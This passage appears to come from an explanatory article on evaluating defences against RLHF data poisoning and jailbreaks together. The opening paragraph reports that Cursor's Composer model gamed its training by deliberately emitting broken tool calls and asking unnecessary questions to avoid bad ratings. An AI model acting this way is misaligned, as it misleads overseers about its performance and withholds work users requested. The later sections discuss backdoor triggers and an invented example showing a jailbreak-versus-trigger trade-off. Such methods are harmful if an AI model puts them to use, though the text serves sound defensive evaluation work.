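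Cursor ran into a different problem with live feedback. Its model, Composer, learned to produce broken tool calls (requests to another program, for example to edit a file) on hard tasks. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) traces this to the data processing, which originally filtered malformed outputs out of the training data. Broken calls therefore avoided the bad scores that failed attempts could earn, so the model did better by breaking the call. This could happen without any user giving a wrong rating, because the ratings for broken calls were missing. Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making edits that users might dislike.

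Even in these cases, honest users differ from attackers because they have no goal that a defence could frustrate and don't change tactics when it improves. But their biased ratings can reach the model through the same feedback buttons as poisoned ones. A limit on how far user ratings can move the model in one update would restrain both, while banning suspicious accounts would help only against poisoning. A developer choosing between the two measures therefore needs to consider honest and hostile feedback together.

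### What a joint evaluation would have to report

Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing a new defence's different qualities together, because improving one can worsen another. They discuss trade-offs involving accuracy, adversarial robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability, but not one between resistance to poisoning and resistance to adversarial inputs. They also note that results in this field routinely cannot be compared, because researchers make different assumptions and use different methods.

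A joint evaluation would add a third kind of data to the two-by-two test. The experimenter would train six models, one with the defence and one without it on each of clean, noisy and poisoned data, and run the same tests on all of them. Each of the four situations corresponds to a different part of the results.

| Situation | Training data | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but noisy raters | Noisy | Plain requests, harmful and harmless |
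| Attacker with feedback access only | Poisoned | Requests that other users might write |
| Attacker with prompt access only | Clean and noisy | Jailbreaks, including ones designed against the defence |
| Attacker with both | Poisoned | The trigger alone, and the trigger with a jailbreak |

A further test combines the two dangers by running ordinary jailbreaks, without the trigger, on the poisoned models. The studies of RLHF poisoning didn't run this test.

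The report would need to state the attacker's budget as both a number of training examples and a share of them, since it is unclear which matters more in preference training. It would also need to say how many attempts each attacker made and what they knew about the defence. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because many defences look strong until someone tries a new attack.

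Experimenters should report results separately for each stage. For a backdoor, they would report how many poisoned records survived screening, how the reward model ranked triggered responses, how often the policy produced the attacker's behaviour, and how often a filter stopped it. They should also say who or what judged the responses. A judge model trained on the same preference data may give high scores to behaviour learned from the poison or bias, much as OpenAI's user test favoured the answers that users had already rewarded.

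Even complete results may not identify a best defence. In the invented example that introduced the two-by-two test, adversarial training on poisoned data lowered jailbreak success from 42% to 12% but raised the trigger's success from 60% to 85%. Neither model is better on both measures. Let $p$ be the share of attack attempts by people who know the trigger, and suppose that everyone else uses jailbreaks. The average success rates are then

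$$42(1-p) + 60p \ \text{(ordinary)}, \qquad 12(1-p) + 85p \ \text{(adversarial)}.$$

The two averages are equal when $p = 30/55$, or about 55%, and adversarial training lowers the average if trigger users make a smaller share of the attempts. On a public chatbot, their share would normally be well below that. However, the average treats all successes as equally harmful, and an attacker who planted a backdoor may intend more harm than a typical jailbreaker. The evaluation can report the four percentages, but the developer has to judge who is likely to attack and how much harm each success would do.

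Small side effects take many attempts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in jailbreak success from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 680 independent attempts on each of the two models being compared. Results also vary between training runs, so an experiment that trains each model only once could mistake an unlucky run for an interaction.

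The timing of the tests matters most for models that learn from live use. Cursor produces a new version every five hours, so an evaluation that takes a full day would cover about one version in five. OpenAI took two days after the full release to conclude that GPT-4o's behaviour was wrong. In that time, Cursor would have produced nine or ten versions, each trained partly on conversations with the one before. A developer working that fast would have to run a short set of tests on every version, run the full evaluation at intervals, and keep an older version ready to restore.
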